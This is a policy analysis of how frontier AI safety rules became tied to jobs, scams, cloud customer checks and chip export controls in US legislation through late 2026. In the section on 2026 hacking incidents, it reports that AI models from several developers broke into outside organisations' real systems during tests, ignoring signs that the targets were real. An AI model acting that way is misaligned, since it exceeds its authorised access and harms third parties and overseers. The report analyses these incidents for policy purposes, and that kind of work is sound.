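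Employers will also have to tell workers and applicants when software is a substantial factor in decisions about hiring, promotion, discipline or dismissal. SB 5 does not require them to audit that software for bias, although the labour committee had approved a requirement for annual bias audits in a separate bill, SB 435. The Senate amendment deleted a section that would have stopped the use of AI from interfering with state employees' union contracts.

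Unions in Connecticut therefore lost some of their own measures in the same bargaining that weakened the frontier section. This is some reason to doubt that a popular partner will protect frontier rules, as supporters of linkage hope.

### Three proposals in Congress

The Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act links jobs to catastrophic risk more closely than any other federal proposal. Senators Josh Hawley, a Missouri Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Connecticut Democrat, introduced it in September 2025. The bill would create a Department of Energy programme to evaluate models trained with more than 10^26 operations and collect evidence on how likely they are to cause an "adverse AI incident". The bill defines that term to include loss of control, use as a weapon by foreign adversaries, threats to critical infrastructure, and serious damage to civil liberties, economic competition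 or healthy labour markets.

Developers would have to take part and hand over information such as code, training data and model weights on request. A developer that refused could not release its model, and would face a penalty of at least $1 million a day if it did. This is far stronger than anything in SB 5. But the bill sets no pass mark, so a developer that cooperated could release a model that had done badly in the tests. The programme would also help the department recommend to Congress a permanent oversight system, which might include a power to block dangerous models.

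Hawley and Blumenthal's bill is unusual among joint bills because it covers jobs and loss of control in one programme, whereas most of the state bills on child protection have separate plans. A short amendment could still delete the reference to labour markets, and the evaluations would go ahead much as before, because the bill is mainly a set of frontier rules with the jobs concern added. This structure protects the frontier rules from the kind of amendment that gutted Tennessee's bill, but it also gives unions little reason to treat the bill as their own.

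Hawley's other proposal, the AI-Related Job Impacts Clarity Act, is a single-subject bill that he introduced with Senator Mark Warner, a Virginia Democrat, in November 2025. Large companies and federal agencies would report to the Department of Labor every quarter how many people they had laid off, hired or retrained because of AI, and how many vacancies they had left unfilled. The department would publish the results. The bill goes further than Connecticut's rule, which covers only layoffs large enough to require a federal notice and would not apply to a company that simply stopped hiring junior staff.

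The bill contains no core safety provision and doesn't mention catastrophic risk. It could still affect frontier policy indirectly, because regular figures on job losses would keep AI in the news. In Kingdon's terms, the figures would be an indicator that a problem is growing. But nothing in the bill would direct that attention to frontier models, and legislators could respond with retraining grants instead of frontier safety rules.

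Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez proposed the most drastic measure in March 2026. Their bill would halt the construction of new AI data centres until Congress passed national safeguards to protect workers, electricity customers and the environment, and to protect the public from dangerous AI products. Sanders has cited AI's risk to humanity as one reason for the pause.

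The proposal uses a pause on data centre construction as leverage on both concerns. AI companies need data centres, so a pause would give them a reason to accept safety rules they would otherwise oppose. But a Congress willing to stop construction would probably be willing to pass the safeguards directly. Even if the pause became law, Congress could end it by passing generous rules for workers and very weak ones for frontier models.

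| Proposal | What it would do about jobs | What it would do about catastrophic risk | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hawley-Blumenthal evaluation bill | Assess possible damage to labour markets | Compulsory evaluation; no release without taking part | Introduced in 2025, not enacted |
| Warner-Hawley reporting bill | Quarterly reports on layoffs and hiring | Nothing | Introduced in 2025, not enacted |
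| Sanders and Ocasio-Cortez pause | Make protections for workers a condition of new data centres | Make AI safety rules another condition | Proposed in 2026, not enacted |

None of these bills' core provisions has had an outcome that can be compared with SB 5's. The bills do show that legislators from both parties connect jobs with frontier AI, though Hawley also pursued the two separately.

### What unions have asked for

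Unions testified on both SB 5 and SB 435 in March 2026. The General Law Committee's *Joint Favorable Report* (2026) summarises the testimony on SB 5. SEIU 32BJ, a service workers' union, called the bill a "promising start" on protecting contracts and preventing biased hiring, and wanted workers to be able to sue. A local branch of the Communications Workers of America wanted to require employers to bargain over AI. In the committee's summary, neither union comments on the frontier section. Others supported that section, including the founder of a company that helps businesses adopt AI and a Democratic representative who called whistleblower protection essential to public safety.

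The testimony on SB 435 was similar. According to the Labor and Public Employees Committee's *Joint Favorable Report* (2026), a Teamsters official described an equipment operator with a perfect 30-year safety record who could lose work because an algorithm rated his last three location signals poorly. Teachers' unions objected to digital monitoring. The head of the Connecticut AFL-CIO, the state's union federation, asked for human review of employment decisions, a ban on tools that fail a bias audit, and data on jobs lost to AI. SB 5's layoff notices partly meet the last request, but they come from employers, and he had suggested asking the people who lost their jobs, whose answers might differ.

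It is a little surprising that unions did not take up the whistleblower section, because they routinely protect employees from retaliation. One likely reason is that the section protects a small number of specialists at AI companies, few of whom belong to these unions. A union also has only a few minutes to speak at a hearing on a bill, and will use them for its own members.

Unions have sometimes gone beyond workplace issues. The actors' union SAG-AFTRA urged Governor Newsom to sign California's SB 1047 in 2024, when the bill contained all five core provisions. Several unions also helped defeat the proposed federal ban on state AI laws, and so protected frontier rules along with labour rules. In Connecticut, however, the unions' detailed requests concerned the workplace. This supports Leicht's argument that allies' demands diverge once they move from opposing a bill to writing one.

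### Whether the same remedies would work

Job loss and catastrophic risk differ in ways that affect what a law should do. A model can put people out of work by doing what its developer and users want. The harm is usually legal, and it spreads across thousands of employers over months or years. A catastrophe, as these laws define it, is a single incident, and legislators can try to prevent it by requiring a few developers to test and secure their models before release.

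For this reason, most labour rules fall on employers and most frontier rules on developers. From a layoff notice, the state learns that a company has replaced its bookkeepers, but not whether the model that replaced them could help someone make a pathogen. A bias audit examines how a hiring tool treats different groups of applicants. The two kinds of law also need different staff. Connecticut's labour commissioner told legislators that her department employed no AI specialists and would struggle even to oversee the bias audits in SB 435.

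Tests of what a model can do are the most promising shared remedy. A model that can work for days without supervision could replace more employees, and it could also do more damage if it pursued the wrong goal or followed a criminal's instructions. The evaluators in the Hawley-Blumenthal programme could measure that ability once and use the result to assess both risks. But they could not forecast layoffs from it alone, since layoffs also depend on prices, regulation and how quickly companies reorganise. The usual responses to job losses are retraining, income support and collective bargaining, none of which makes a model safer.

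The strongest argument for the data-centre pause as a joint measure is that limiting computing power could address both problems by slowing the development and use of more capable models. However, developers could still train dangerous models in existing data centres, and construction workers would lose jobs that the building boom now provides. Their unions have good reason to oppose a pause that other unions might welcome.

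## Fraud and cybercrime: scam laws, cloud customer checks and the hacking incidents of 2026

Scams seem a more promising issue to link to frontier AI rules than layoffs, because scams are already illegal, their victims can testify, and both parties want to stop them. But Congress has aimed its measures on scams and deepfakes mostly at offenders and the platforms that carry the content. Cybercrime has brought frontier developers much closer to federal regulation, first through a little-known rule for cloud companies and then, in 2026, because their own models broke into other organisations' systems.

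### Federal measures on deepfakes and scams

The TAKE IT DOWN Act, on intimate images published without consent, is the only enacted law in Steptoe's *Federal Artificial Intelligence Legislative Tracker* (2026), which follows selected AI bills up to 3 August 2026. Ted Cruz wrote it with the Democrat Amy Klobuchar and soon afterwards tried to pause state AI laws. The House passed the Act 409–2, according to the Senate Commerce Committee's *TAKE IT DOWN Act Passes the House, Heads to President Trump’s Desk*, and Trump signed it on 19 May 2025.

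The U.S. *TAKE IT DOWN Act* (2025) treats an AI-made "digital forgery" much like a real photograph. Someone who knowingly publishes one of an adult without consent, and causes or intends harm, can go to prison for up to two years. The maximum is three years if the victim is a minor. The Congressional Research Service's *The TAKE IT DOWN Act* (2025) explains that the criminal ban took effect immediately. Platforms that mainly host users' content had a year to set up a removal process, and must now take an image down within 48 hours of a valid request. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) enforces that duty.

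The Act does not regulate the software that makes the images. If a student uses an image generator to make a fake nude image of a classmate and posts it, the student commits a crime and the social network has to remove the image. The generator's developer has no duty under the Act unless it also runs a covered platform. Cruz could therefore support both this law and a pause on state AI laws without contradicting himself.

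Other federal bills follow the same pattern. The table is based mainly on Steptoe's tracker, with later legislative steps from Roll Call's *AI deepfakes bill advanced by Senate Judiciary Committee* (2026), Bloomberg Government's *House Panel Advances Bills to Mitigate AI-Driven Financial Fraud* (2026) and Reddick's *House passes bill to equip local law enforcement with scam-fighting tools* (2026).

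| Bill | Main effect | Latest known step |
|---|---|---|
| DEFIANCE Act | Victims of sexual deepfakes could sue people who knowingly make or share them | Passed the Senate, January 2026 |
| NO FAKES Act | People would control AI copies of their voice and likeness; platforms would remove unauthorised ones | Cleared a Senate committee, June 2026 |
| AI Fraud Accountability Act | New crime of using a digital impersonation to defraud | Introduced |
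| AI Fraud Deterrence Act | Higher penalties for fraud committed with AI | Introduced |
| SCAM Act | Platforms would have to verify advertisers and look for fraudulent adverts | Introduced |
| H.R. 2152 | Federal agencies would write a strategy on AI fraud in finance | Cleared a House committee, May 2026 |
| Guarding Unprotected Aging Retirees from Deception Act | Local police could spend existing federal grants on investigating scams | Passed the House, September 2026 |
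| AI Labeling Act | Providers of generative AI would have to label what their systems produce | Introduced |

Only the labelling bill puts its main duty on AI companies specifically, and labelling fake videos is unrelated to catastrophic risk. S&P Global (2026) reports that the NO FAKES Act cleared its committee unanimously with the support of Hollywood, the recording industry and major technology firms. Companies seldom support a bill that would force them to change how they build their models.

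U.S. Congress' *AI Fraud Accountability Act of 2026* (2026) is one of the two bills most directly about AI fraud. It would allow prison sentences of up to three years for scammers who use AI to pose as a real or imaginary person. It would also create a working group on detecting and tracing impersonations. The bill lists banks, hospitals, shops, telephone companies and social media platforms as members, but not AI developers.

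U.S. Congress' *AI Fraud Deterrence Act* (2025) opens with scammers who used AI to imitate the voices of White House Chief of Staff Susie Wiles and Secretary of State Marco Rubio. It would raise the maximum fines to $1 million for wire fraud and $2 million for bank fraud when the offender used AI. Ted Lieu, the California Democrat who introduced the bill, had also introduced an AI Kill Switch Act by August 2026. That act would impose some of the strongest duties on AI companies that any member of Congress has proposed, but Lieu included none of them in the popular fraud bill.

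Some people in the fraud debate do want to regulate the companies that make the tools scammers use. At a Senate hearing that Legis1 covered, Ben Winters of the Consumer Federation of America complained that "tech companies are too often allowed to avoid accountability". Senator Maggie Hassan asked voice-cloning companies whether they did more than make users promise not to misuse their products, according to Biometric Update's *AI voice fraud draws new congressional scrutiny*. Consumer Reports had found that most of the leading products it examined lacked strong technical barriers to cloning a voice without consent.

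Even if Congress required such barriers, the law would not address most frontier risk. A voice cloner can be a small, cheap model, far below the computing threshold in the frontier laws. A filter that recognises common scam phrases is useful, but it does not show whether a much larger model can attack a power grid.

### How a cybercrime order became an AI rule

On 19 January 2021, the day before he left office, Trump ordered the Commerce Department to write rules for cloud companies, which rent out computing power over the internet. According to the order, *Taking Additional Steps To Address the National Emergency* (White House, 2021), foreign hackers were renting American servers for their attacks, then moving to other servers and destroying the evidence before investigators could obtain the records. The rules would require cloud providers to verify the identity of foreign customers and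 keep details such as their addresses and means of payment. *Statement from National Security Advisor Robert C. O'Brien* (O'Brien, 2021), which like the order is not about AI, says the order closed a critical security loophole.

Trump's order relied on emergency economic powers that let a president regulate foreign transactions, and on a national emergency over hacking declared in 2015. In October 2023, President Biden's executive order on AI built on Trump's order and told the Commerce Department to make cloud providers keep records when foreign customers trained certain large models. In January 2024, Commerce proposed one rule to carry out both orders.

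The first part of the rule copied the "know your customer" checks that banks make. The second would have given cloud providers 15 days to report any deal in which a foreign customer trained, or could train, a large AI model that might be useful for hacking. The 15 days would have started when the provider knew of the deal or realised that one was highly probable (Nixon Peabody, *Overview of the new rules regulating infrastructure as a service*, 2024). The proposal left the technical threshold for such models to later notices. Kelley Drye's *Commerce Proposes KYC and Other Cybersecurity Requirements on Cloud Services* notes that Commerce asked for comments on the definition.

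The Bureau of Industry and Security's announcement, *Commerce Proposes Rule to Advance U.S. National Security Interests* (2024), cited both the newer national security risks of frontier models and older dangers that customer checks help companies spot, including fraud, theft and terrorism.

Biden's officials could link AI safety to hacking without winning legislators' votes, because they already had a legal power to deal with hacking. Because the rule relied on that power, Commerce defined the models to be reported by their possible use in hacking. On paper, this left out a model that could design pathogens but not attack computers, though in practice the most capable general models would probably have qualified anyway.

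The cloud rule also applied only to foreign customers. Commerce proposed a separate rule in 2024 that would have required American developers to report training runs above 10^26 operations, according to Steptoe's *BIS Proposes New Reporting Requirements for Advanced AI Models and Computing Clusters*. The cloud rule contained none of the five core safety provisions and would not have made developers test or secure anything. It would have shown the government who was training a large model on rented computers, which is useful to know before imposing safety duties.

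Business groups directed much of their criticism at the customer checks. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2024) wanted the government to revise or rescind the 2021 order and called the checks costly, hard on small businesses and ineffective against large-scale abuse. ITIF, a technology policy think tank, found no clear public evidence that the rule was necessary or would work, and feared that foreign customers would lose trust in American cloud companies (*Comments to the Department of Commerce Regarding the Use of US IaaS*, 2024). SIIA, a software industry association, supported action against cyber threats but objected to legal inconsistencies and overly broad definitions.

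The AI reports therefore became part of an older dispute about cloud customers. The older measure may have been a burden on the AI reports, whereas people who worry about linkage usually expect the frontier clause to burden a popular measure.

### What happened to the cloud rule after January 2025

Trump rescinded Biden's AI order after returning to office (Insurance Journal, 2025). That removed the instruction to collect reports on AI training but did not affect Trump's own 2021 order, so Commerce could still have finished the customer checks.

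The Commerce Department does not seem to have finalised its proposed rule on cloud customer checks. AGORA's *AI Cloud KYC Proposed Rule (Department of Commerce)* listed it as still proposed in March 2025. VOVE ID's *KYC for Cloud and AI Providers*, a guide from an identity-checking company, still described a final version as expected in 2026. The guide adds that by January 2026 Commerce had written customer checks into its licence conditions for exporting advanced AI chips. If so, part of the idea survived in another programme.

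The proposal has stalled without a final outcome, but after almost three years the AI reports look lost. Relying on an existing power allowed one administration to act without Congress, but it also meant the next could abandon the AI reports with a signature. Pairing the reports with anti-hacking measures that Trump himself had backed did not save them.

### The models that entered real systems

By 2026 the danger no longer depended on a foreign customer renting American servers. Anthropic had at first kept Mythos from the public because of its hacking abilities, and other American developers were close to building models with similar abilities.

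In early June Trump signed an order called *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*. In the same week, according to Khan's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026), OpenAI published a blueprint for federal rules, its chief executive Sam Altman met congressional leaders, and a bipartisan draft bill on AI was circulating in the House. This looks very much like one of Kingdon's policy windows.

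OpenAI then held talks with the administration about the framework Trump had ordered. According to OpenAI's *Keeping America out in front on AI*, the company wanted the Commerce Department's AI testing centre to play a central part in deciding which frontier systems to review, by what criteria and how quickly. Less than four months earlier, the White House had opposed Utah's bill on frontier safety plans. Opposing that bill is compatible with ordering the framework, since the administration objected to states making the rules. But it had now accepted that someone in government should examine frontier models, although its own security framework was only voluntary.

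Between 30 July and 9 September, Anthropic disclosed four incidents in which Claude models entered outside organisations' systems during cybersecurity tests. In its own review, *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents*, the company judged the behaviour misaligned because the models had discounted evidence that their surroundings were real and pursued their tasks recklessly. CNN and The Indian Express reported that Meta and Google had confirmed their models also entered real companies' systems during tests. OpenAI disclosed intrusions of its own. The cloud rule would not have caught these incidents, because American companies were testing their own models.

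One of the first federal responses came through consumer protection law. CBS News reported in October that the FTC had subpoenaed Anthropic and OpenAI over possible violations and had reportedly asked for documents on safety incidents and safeguards. Axios reported later that month that the agency was demanding testimony from Anthropic executives. The FTC relied on its power over unfair or deceptive practices, which it also uses to enforce the removal duty in the TAKE IT DOWN Act. That power works well against a company that has misled its customers about safety, but it is harder to apply when a model breaks into the network of someone who was never the developer's customer.

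The European Commission also asked Anthropic and OpenAI how they contained and tested their models. On 4 December Reuters, citing Bloomberg, reported that the Commission planned to open formal investigations of both companies, perhaps within the month.

Members of Congress had already introduced several bills that treated frontier AI as a security problem. Steptoe's tracker listed these three in early August, before much of the summer's news.

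| Bill | What it would do | Core safety provisions |
|---|---|---|
| AI Kill Switch Act | Companies must be able to cut off users or shut a system down, and must report incidents within 15 days; the homeland security secretary could order a response and would audit compliance | Incident reporting; power to order corrections |
| AI Incident Reporting Act | Developers must report certain activity within seven days if Commerce decides their models could pose significant security and health risks | Incident reporting |
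| Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act | Companies could share information on AI security risks, or agree to delay a dangerous model, without breaking antitrust law | None |

Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, partnered with Lieu on the Kill Switch Act and also introduced the reporting bill. None of the joint bills in Republican-led states had included a power to order corrections. The third bill takes its approach from ordinary cybersecurity policy, which has long encouraged companies to warn one another about attacks. Trump's 2021 order had also called for more voluntary information sharing among cloud providers.

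### OpenAI's policy-window statement

On 9 September Chris Lehane, OpenAI's head of global affairs, asked Congress to make frontier safety rules mandatory before it adjourned. In *The AI policy window is open. We need to act*, Lehane (2026) called for common testing, independent assessment, stronger security and clear rules on reporting incidents. Unlike Kingdon's policy window, the one Lehane describes closes when AI becomes too capable for the institutions meant to govern it.

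In March 2025, OpenAI suggested that the federal government might give AI companies some relief from state rules in return for voluntary access to their models, Insurance Journal reports. By July 2026, however, Lehane (2026), in *The US is advancing AI safety through state and federal action*, presented the frontier laws of California, New York and Illinois as the start of a national standard. In September he endorsed four more California bills. He admitted that OpenAI had not supported some of them before, and attributed the change to the recent jump in AI's capabilities.

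One of his proposals closely fits the summer's incidents. It would require a developer to notify the victim promptly in writing if a model under development or evaluation gets past another organisation's security without permission and materially accesses, alters or destroys protected systems or confidential information. The duty would cover break-ins far too small to count as catastrophes under the state frontier laws, because it depends on unauthorised access rather than the scale of the harm.

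OpenAI's interests are a reason for caution here. Uniform national rules would be easier for it to follow than many different state ones, and it benefits from an early say in rules it must obey. Its June blueprint also left out the strongest core provision. The Institute for Security and Technology, where Khan works, points out that the evaluator in OpenAI's plan could not block a release. Anthropic proposed eight days later that government should have that power, under a testing system modelled on aviation.

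Two leading developers have now asked for binding federal rules. Their support removes much of the industry opposition that usually gives legislators a reason to delete a frontier AI clause, although other companies may still lobby against it.

### Shared remedies and public attention

The three links differ in how much attention the existing concern attracted and in how far its remedies overlapped with frontier rules.

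| Existing concern | Public attention | Overlap with frontier remedies | Result for frontier rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scams and deepfakes | High | Slight | No core provision in the main bills |
| Foreign hackers on American cloud services | Low | Considerable | Reports on AI training proposed, then stalled |
| Hacking by frontier models | High | Very large | Bills with core provisions and support from developers; none enacted by August 2026 |

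Public attention alone did little for frontier AI safety. A 409–2 vote shows that Congress will act quickly against AI deepfakes, but the remedy did not require it to look inside a frontier laboratory. Under the proposed cloud rule, the same customer records could help investigators find a hacker and help officials find someone training a dangerous model. That overlap was enough to get the AI reports into the rule, though hardly any voters had heard of it.

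The overlap between frontier AI safety and concerns about fraud and cybercrime seems to explain what officials propose better than whether their proposals survive. The cloud rule addressed both but stalled after it lost political support. In 2026 attention and overlap rose together, so we cannot tell from the hacking incidents which mattered more. Frontier AI rules also did not always need a break-in to pass. Illinois enacted SB 315, which requires audits, before Anthropic's first disclosure.

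But the hacking incidents did remove a weakness of most linked bills, which is that legislators can separate the two concerns. In Tennessee, they could cut the duties on catastrophic risk and keep the ones on children. They can't do this to the AI Kill Switch Act, because the break-in that worries the public is also the frontier risk. Opponents could still weaken the bill by extending its deadlines or narrowing the list of companies, as they have done elsewhere.

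### What a cybersecurity law might leave out

Treating frontier AI as a cybersecurity problem has a serious drawback, because hacking is only one of the dangers that frontier laws address. OpenAI's *Public policy agenda* lists cyber risks alongside chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. The remedies for these overlap only partly. Protecting a model's weights from theft and having a working shutdown switch help against all of them. But a law written around hacking gives a security agency little reason to hire biologists, so the agency could become very good at testing whether a model can penetrate a bank's network and learn nothing about whether it can help an amateur grow a virus.

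Loss of control is a closer fit, since it covers a model entering a system its developer never meant it to enter. Legislators could still see only a security failure and require better isolation for tests, which may well make the next test safer. Anthropic called the behaviour misaligned because the models ignored signs that the targets were real, and legislators might not ask why they did so. Lehane's statement addresses this by calling for developers to monitor models for misaligned behaviour, including during internal use. A bill could require that monitoring, but notifying the hacked company would not be a substitute for it.

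Cybersecurity policy also tends to rely on confidential exchanges between companies and government, because publishing a weakness helps attackers. The state frontier AI laws rely more on publication. A federal system built by security officials might give the government better information than California gets, but leave everyone else with less.

The AI Incident Reporting Act avoids part of the problem by covering risks to public health as well as national security. California's AB 1864, one of the bills Lehane endorsed, deals with biology separately. It would require companies that make synthetic DNA, or the machines that produce it, to follow federal screening standards. That could stop some would-be attackers whatever advice an AI had given them. But the duty falls on those companies, so Congress could copy the bill and pass the Kill Switch Act without requiring any AI developer to test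 whether its model can help someone design a pathogen.

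## Competition with China: chip export controls in defence bills

In early December 2026, congressional leaders were preparing to add three bills on AI chips and chipmaking equipment to the annual defence bill. The three bills' main purpose is to stop China from catching up in AI. Chip controls can also help a government find out who can train a frontier model, so people who worry about catastrophic risk are interested in them too.

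### What a government can do by controlling chips

Developers need very large numbers of specialised chips to train a frontier model, and Nvidia, an American company, designs most of the best ones. The United States can make large training runs slower and more expensive in a rival country by restricting exports. If it also tracks the chips, it can learn who has enough to train a model that the frontier laws would cover.

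A rough calculation shows why counting chips is useful. Nvidia's H100, from 2022, performs about 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second during training, or about 3.1 × 10^21 over 90 days. A developer would need about 32,000 of these chips to reach 10^26 operations in that time. Newer chips are faster, so the number needed falls every year, but few organisations could assemble that much computing power without appearing in sales records. However, counting chips shows only who could train such a model. The same chips might be answering customers' questions, so officials would also need a way to check what the chips were doing.

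A law meant to slow China can be limited to banning chip sales there, but monitoring large training runs would require records from friendly countries and from the United States itself, where the leading American developers do much of their training.

### The GAIN AI Act and the 2025 defence bill

Senators Jim Banks, an Indiana Republican, and Elizabeth Warren, a Massachusetts Democrat, proposed the GAIN AI Act as an amendment to the 2025 defence bill. The text in the Congressional Record, *GAIN AI Act of 2025* (2025), would have required companies to offer advanced chips to American buyers for at least 15 business days before selling them to a country under an American arms embargo or to another "country of concern". A company would also have had to certify that it had no backlog of American orders and was not giving foreign customers better prices. The Commerce Department would have had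 to refuse an export licence to any company that did not certify this.

The senators also wanted Commerce to refuse all licences for the most powerful chips, but they put that in a non-binding statement of policy. The amendment set no rules for how buyers used the chips. It would have created a portal listing planned sales, but only so that American companies could claim the chips first.

The defence bill was an attractive vehicle for chip export controls because Congress has passed one every year for more than half a century. Members do not want to explain a vote against military pay, so a measure that reaches the final text is almost certain to become law. Sponsors also use the bill to pass measures that have less to do with defence than export controls do. Ripon Advance's *Several Nunn-backed provisions secured in final NDAA* (2025) lists survivor benefits for the families of firefighters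 who die of job-related cancers among the additions to the 2025 bill.

In September 2025 Roger Wicker, chair of the Senate Armed Services Committee, proposed adding the chip rule to the defence bill along with other export controls and sanctions, according to Export Compliance Daily's *Key Senator Eyes Adding Export Control, Sanctions Provisions to NDAA* (2025). Trump's AI adviser David Sacks urged Senate Republicans to drop the rule. Akin Gump's *White House Pushes Back on GAIN AI Act* (2025) reports that the administration thought the rule would undermine its plan to flood world markets with American chips and might conflict with its recent deals on chip sales to China.

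The Senate kept the rule anyway and passed the bill 77–20 in October. Washington Technology's *AI export control bill passes Senate as NDAA amendment* (2025) describes the package of amendments containing the rule as noncontroversial. The House version did not include the rule, and in December Nextgov's *Bill prioritizing American customers for AI chips not expected to make it* (2025) reported that negotiators would leave it out of the final text. Microsoft and Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI) had supported the rule, while Nvidia and the Semiconductor Industry Association had opposed it. Trump signed the defence bill on 18 December, according to AI Law Wiki's *NDAA FY2026 AI Provisions*.

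The rule was in only one chamber's bill, and both the White House and Nvidia, the world's leading AI chip company, opposed it. Banks later told Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, that the company had spent $5 million lobbying against the bill. Concern about China was not enough to save the rule, though Nextgov expected a separate measure on investment in Chinese technology to stay in the bill.

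### Three chip bills in 2026

Banks and Warren tried again the next year with broader support. In July 2026 the Senate's defence bill was set to include three chip bills, according to *Chips bills poised for NDAA ride* (Office of Senator Jim Banks, 2026). The House Foreign Affairs Committee had already approved versions of all three. The House passed its own defence bill on 22 July without them, though it attached a bill on voter eligibility (*LaHood's priorities included in House-approved 2027 NDAA*, Ripon Advance, 2026).

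The table's account of the negotiated bills comes from *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026), which draws on Bloomberg's reporting.

| Bill | What it would do | Slows China? | Helps monitor large training runs? |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Overwatch Act | Ban sales of chips like Nvidia's Blackwell to China and other countries of concern for at least 18 months; give Congress 30 days to block licences for other advanced chips; restrict Chinese firms' remote use of chips in foreign data centres | Yes | No |
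| MATCH Act | Restrict sales and servicing of Dutch and Japanese chipmaking equipment, with 150 days for allies to align their own controls | Yes | No |
| Chip Security Act | Require location tracking or inventory checks for advanced chips sent abroad | Yes, by exposing smuggling | Partly, and only outside the United States |

A scandal then brought the bills public attention of a kind that frontier safety rules have rarely had. Lawmakers were investigating how Nvidia's chips reached China, the company's sales to the Singapore-based firm Megaspeed, and Huang's undisclosed relationship with a former Megaspeed executive. *The Nvidia Fiasco Is an Opportunity for Congress* (Scissors and Wong, 2026) urged legislators to take advantage of the scandal, and Talking Points Memo's *Why Republicans Joining Dems in Pledges to Go After Chip Export Controls* described anger at Nvidia spreading in both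 parties.

On 16 November the Commerce Department also proposed requiring licences for chip shipments to Malaysia, Thailand, Indonesia, Singapore and Brazil, to stop Chinese customers from using data centres there remotely. The Wall Street Journal, as quoted in Political Wire's *Commerce Moves to Crack Down On Chip Exports* (2026), saw this as a sign that the Huang affair was influencing policy. The proposed rule gives the commerce secretary wide discretion over which buyers need extra safeguards, according to Wang's *U.S. to Clamp Down On AI Chip Loophole Ahead Of Trump Meeting* (2026).

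On 3 December, Huang told the Senate Banking Committee that he believed smugglers were getting computers with Nvidia chips into China (Mollman (2026), *Jensen Huang meets Senate scrutiny over AI and national security*). The committee's chairman, Tim Scott, opened the hearing by saying that "our national security was jeopardized" (Hendrix (2026), *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee*). Shortly before the hearing, Scott had agreed to let all three bills into the defence package, his first sign of support for them, according to Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026).

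Scott was the last lawmaker whose approval the sponsors needed, and House and Senate leaders had already agreed to include the bills. The bills are therefore in a much stronger position than the GAIN AI Act was a year earlier. But as of 4 December the leaders had not published the final text, so the outcome of the three bills is undecided.

### Location checks and the core safety provisions

The U.S. Senate's *Chip Security Act* (2025) comes closest to letting a government monitor AI training. The version Senator Tom Cotton introduced in May 2025 would give the Commerce Department 180 days to require that advanced chips have a way to verify their location before they are exported. Exporters would have to report credible evidence that a chip had moved, reached a different user or been tampered with. Commerce could keep a record of each exported chip's location and current user, and would study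 "workload verification", which means checking what kind of computing a chip is doing.

An agency with those records and a reliable workload check could spot a very large training run in a foreign data centre. But Cotton's bill presents them as tools against smuggling and theft, and suggests that better tracking would let American companies send larger shipments to friendly countries. Because the records cover only exported chips, officials couldn't use them to detect a dangerous model being trained in the United States.

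Other drafts gave companies more time and more choice. An August 2025 version filed with the House Rules Committee (2025) allowed a year for the location requirement. Another draft on the committee's website let companies use periodic audits or certify that all their chips were accounted for. The House Foreign Affairs Committee's March 2026 version also allowed audits. In *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, Rehman (2026), who admits having no legal experience, sensibly objects that a smuggler who knows when the inspector is coming can move the chips first, and would prefer random inspections.

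The Center for AI Safety Action Fund, the center's political arm, campaigns for the bill mainly as a way to keep chips from foreign adversaries. In *The Chip Security Act*, the group answers Nvidia's warnings about "kill switches" by insisting that the bill forbids them, but the clause it quotes only prevents anyone from reading the bill as requiring one. A remote off switch is probably the closest hardware equivalent to a government's power to block a model's release, and the group is winning support partly by promising not to seek that kind of control.

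None of these chip measures contains a core safety provision, even as first introduced. The exporter's reports cover missing chips, and the audits check that equipment is where it should be. Neither covers dangerous behaviour by a model or a developer's compliance with a safety framework. Under the AI Overwatch Act, Commerce could block a chip sale to China but not the release of a model in California.

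Chip controls might still reduce catastrophic risk indirectly. If they widened the American lead, developers could spend more time testing their models without falling behind. But developers could equally use the lead to build more powerful models, and none of the chip bills would require them to use it for safety.

### What critics think the controls would cost

Brookings' *Why the GAIN AI Act would undermine US AI preeminence* argues that making foreign buyers wait behind American ones would damage the world market for American chips. The concern is reasonable, because a customer who can lose an order to any American company has good reason to look for another supplier. Nvidia already gets little revenue from China for its best products, but it still earned $2.4 billion there last quarter from less advanced chips, according to Faisal. ASML, the Dutch company whose machines the MATCH Act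 would restrict, expects about a fifth of its revenue this year to come from China.

The Center for Cybersecurity Policy's *Congress' Proposed Chip Security Act Threatens to Create New Cyber Vulnerabilities* warns that location tracking could give attackers a way in. That risk depends on the design, and an inventory check by a human inspector would avoid it. The claim that tracking is impractical has become harder to defend. Newsroom America relays a report in MIT Technology Review that Nvidia privately told Representative Bill Foster, who supports the bill, that the bill's requirements were technically feasible. Nvidia has since announced that it will require many of its foreign cloud customers to use software that can track processors for government audits.

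Other critics object to attaching the chip measures to the defence bill. Todd Tiahrt, a former Republican congressman, argues in *Congress Should Pass a Clean NDAA* (2026) that Congress should leave them out to avoid harming the industry. Attaching them does deny members a separate vote on each one. Supporters could reply that the House Foreign Affairs Committee examined all three and that Nvidia had more than a year to make its case.

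### Leicht on the language of a race

After Trump won the 2024 election, many organisations working on frontier AI policy began promising that their proposals would help America "beat China". In *The Real Sycophancy Problem*, Leicht thinks this often backfired. Republican officials could see that the organisations had changed their message, and stopped regarding them as neutral experts. Democrats might also reject policies that sounded too Republican.

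Leicht's other complaint is that the language helped justify decisions these groups opposed. His example is the Trump administration's decision to scrap the Biden-era "diffusion framework", which restricted exports of AI chips to much of the world. The decision cleared the way for large sales to the Middle East, and the administration defended it by saying that America had to win the AI race. Most frontier policy groups disagreed with the decision, but Leicht argues that they had helped make its justification sound normal.

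It is hard to say how much they contributed, and Leicht cautions against exaggerating it. Chip companies had strong commercial reasons to want the framework gone, and the White House hardly needed safety groups' help to start describing AI as a race. Leicht is more persuasive when he argues that describing it this way does little to settle which policy to adopt. ARI supported the GAIN AI Act because advanced chips would let the American AI industry lead (MacKenzie, in *Senate NDAA Includes US-First AI Chip Sales Provision*). Sacks and Brookings opposed the same act because they thought it would weaken American leadership. They disagreed about whether selling chips abroad helps America win, so an advocate who persuades a senator that there is a race still has to persuade her about exports.

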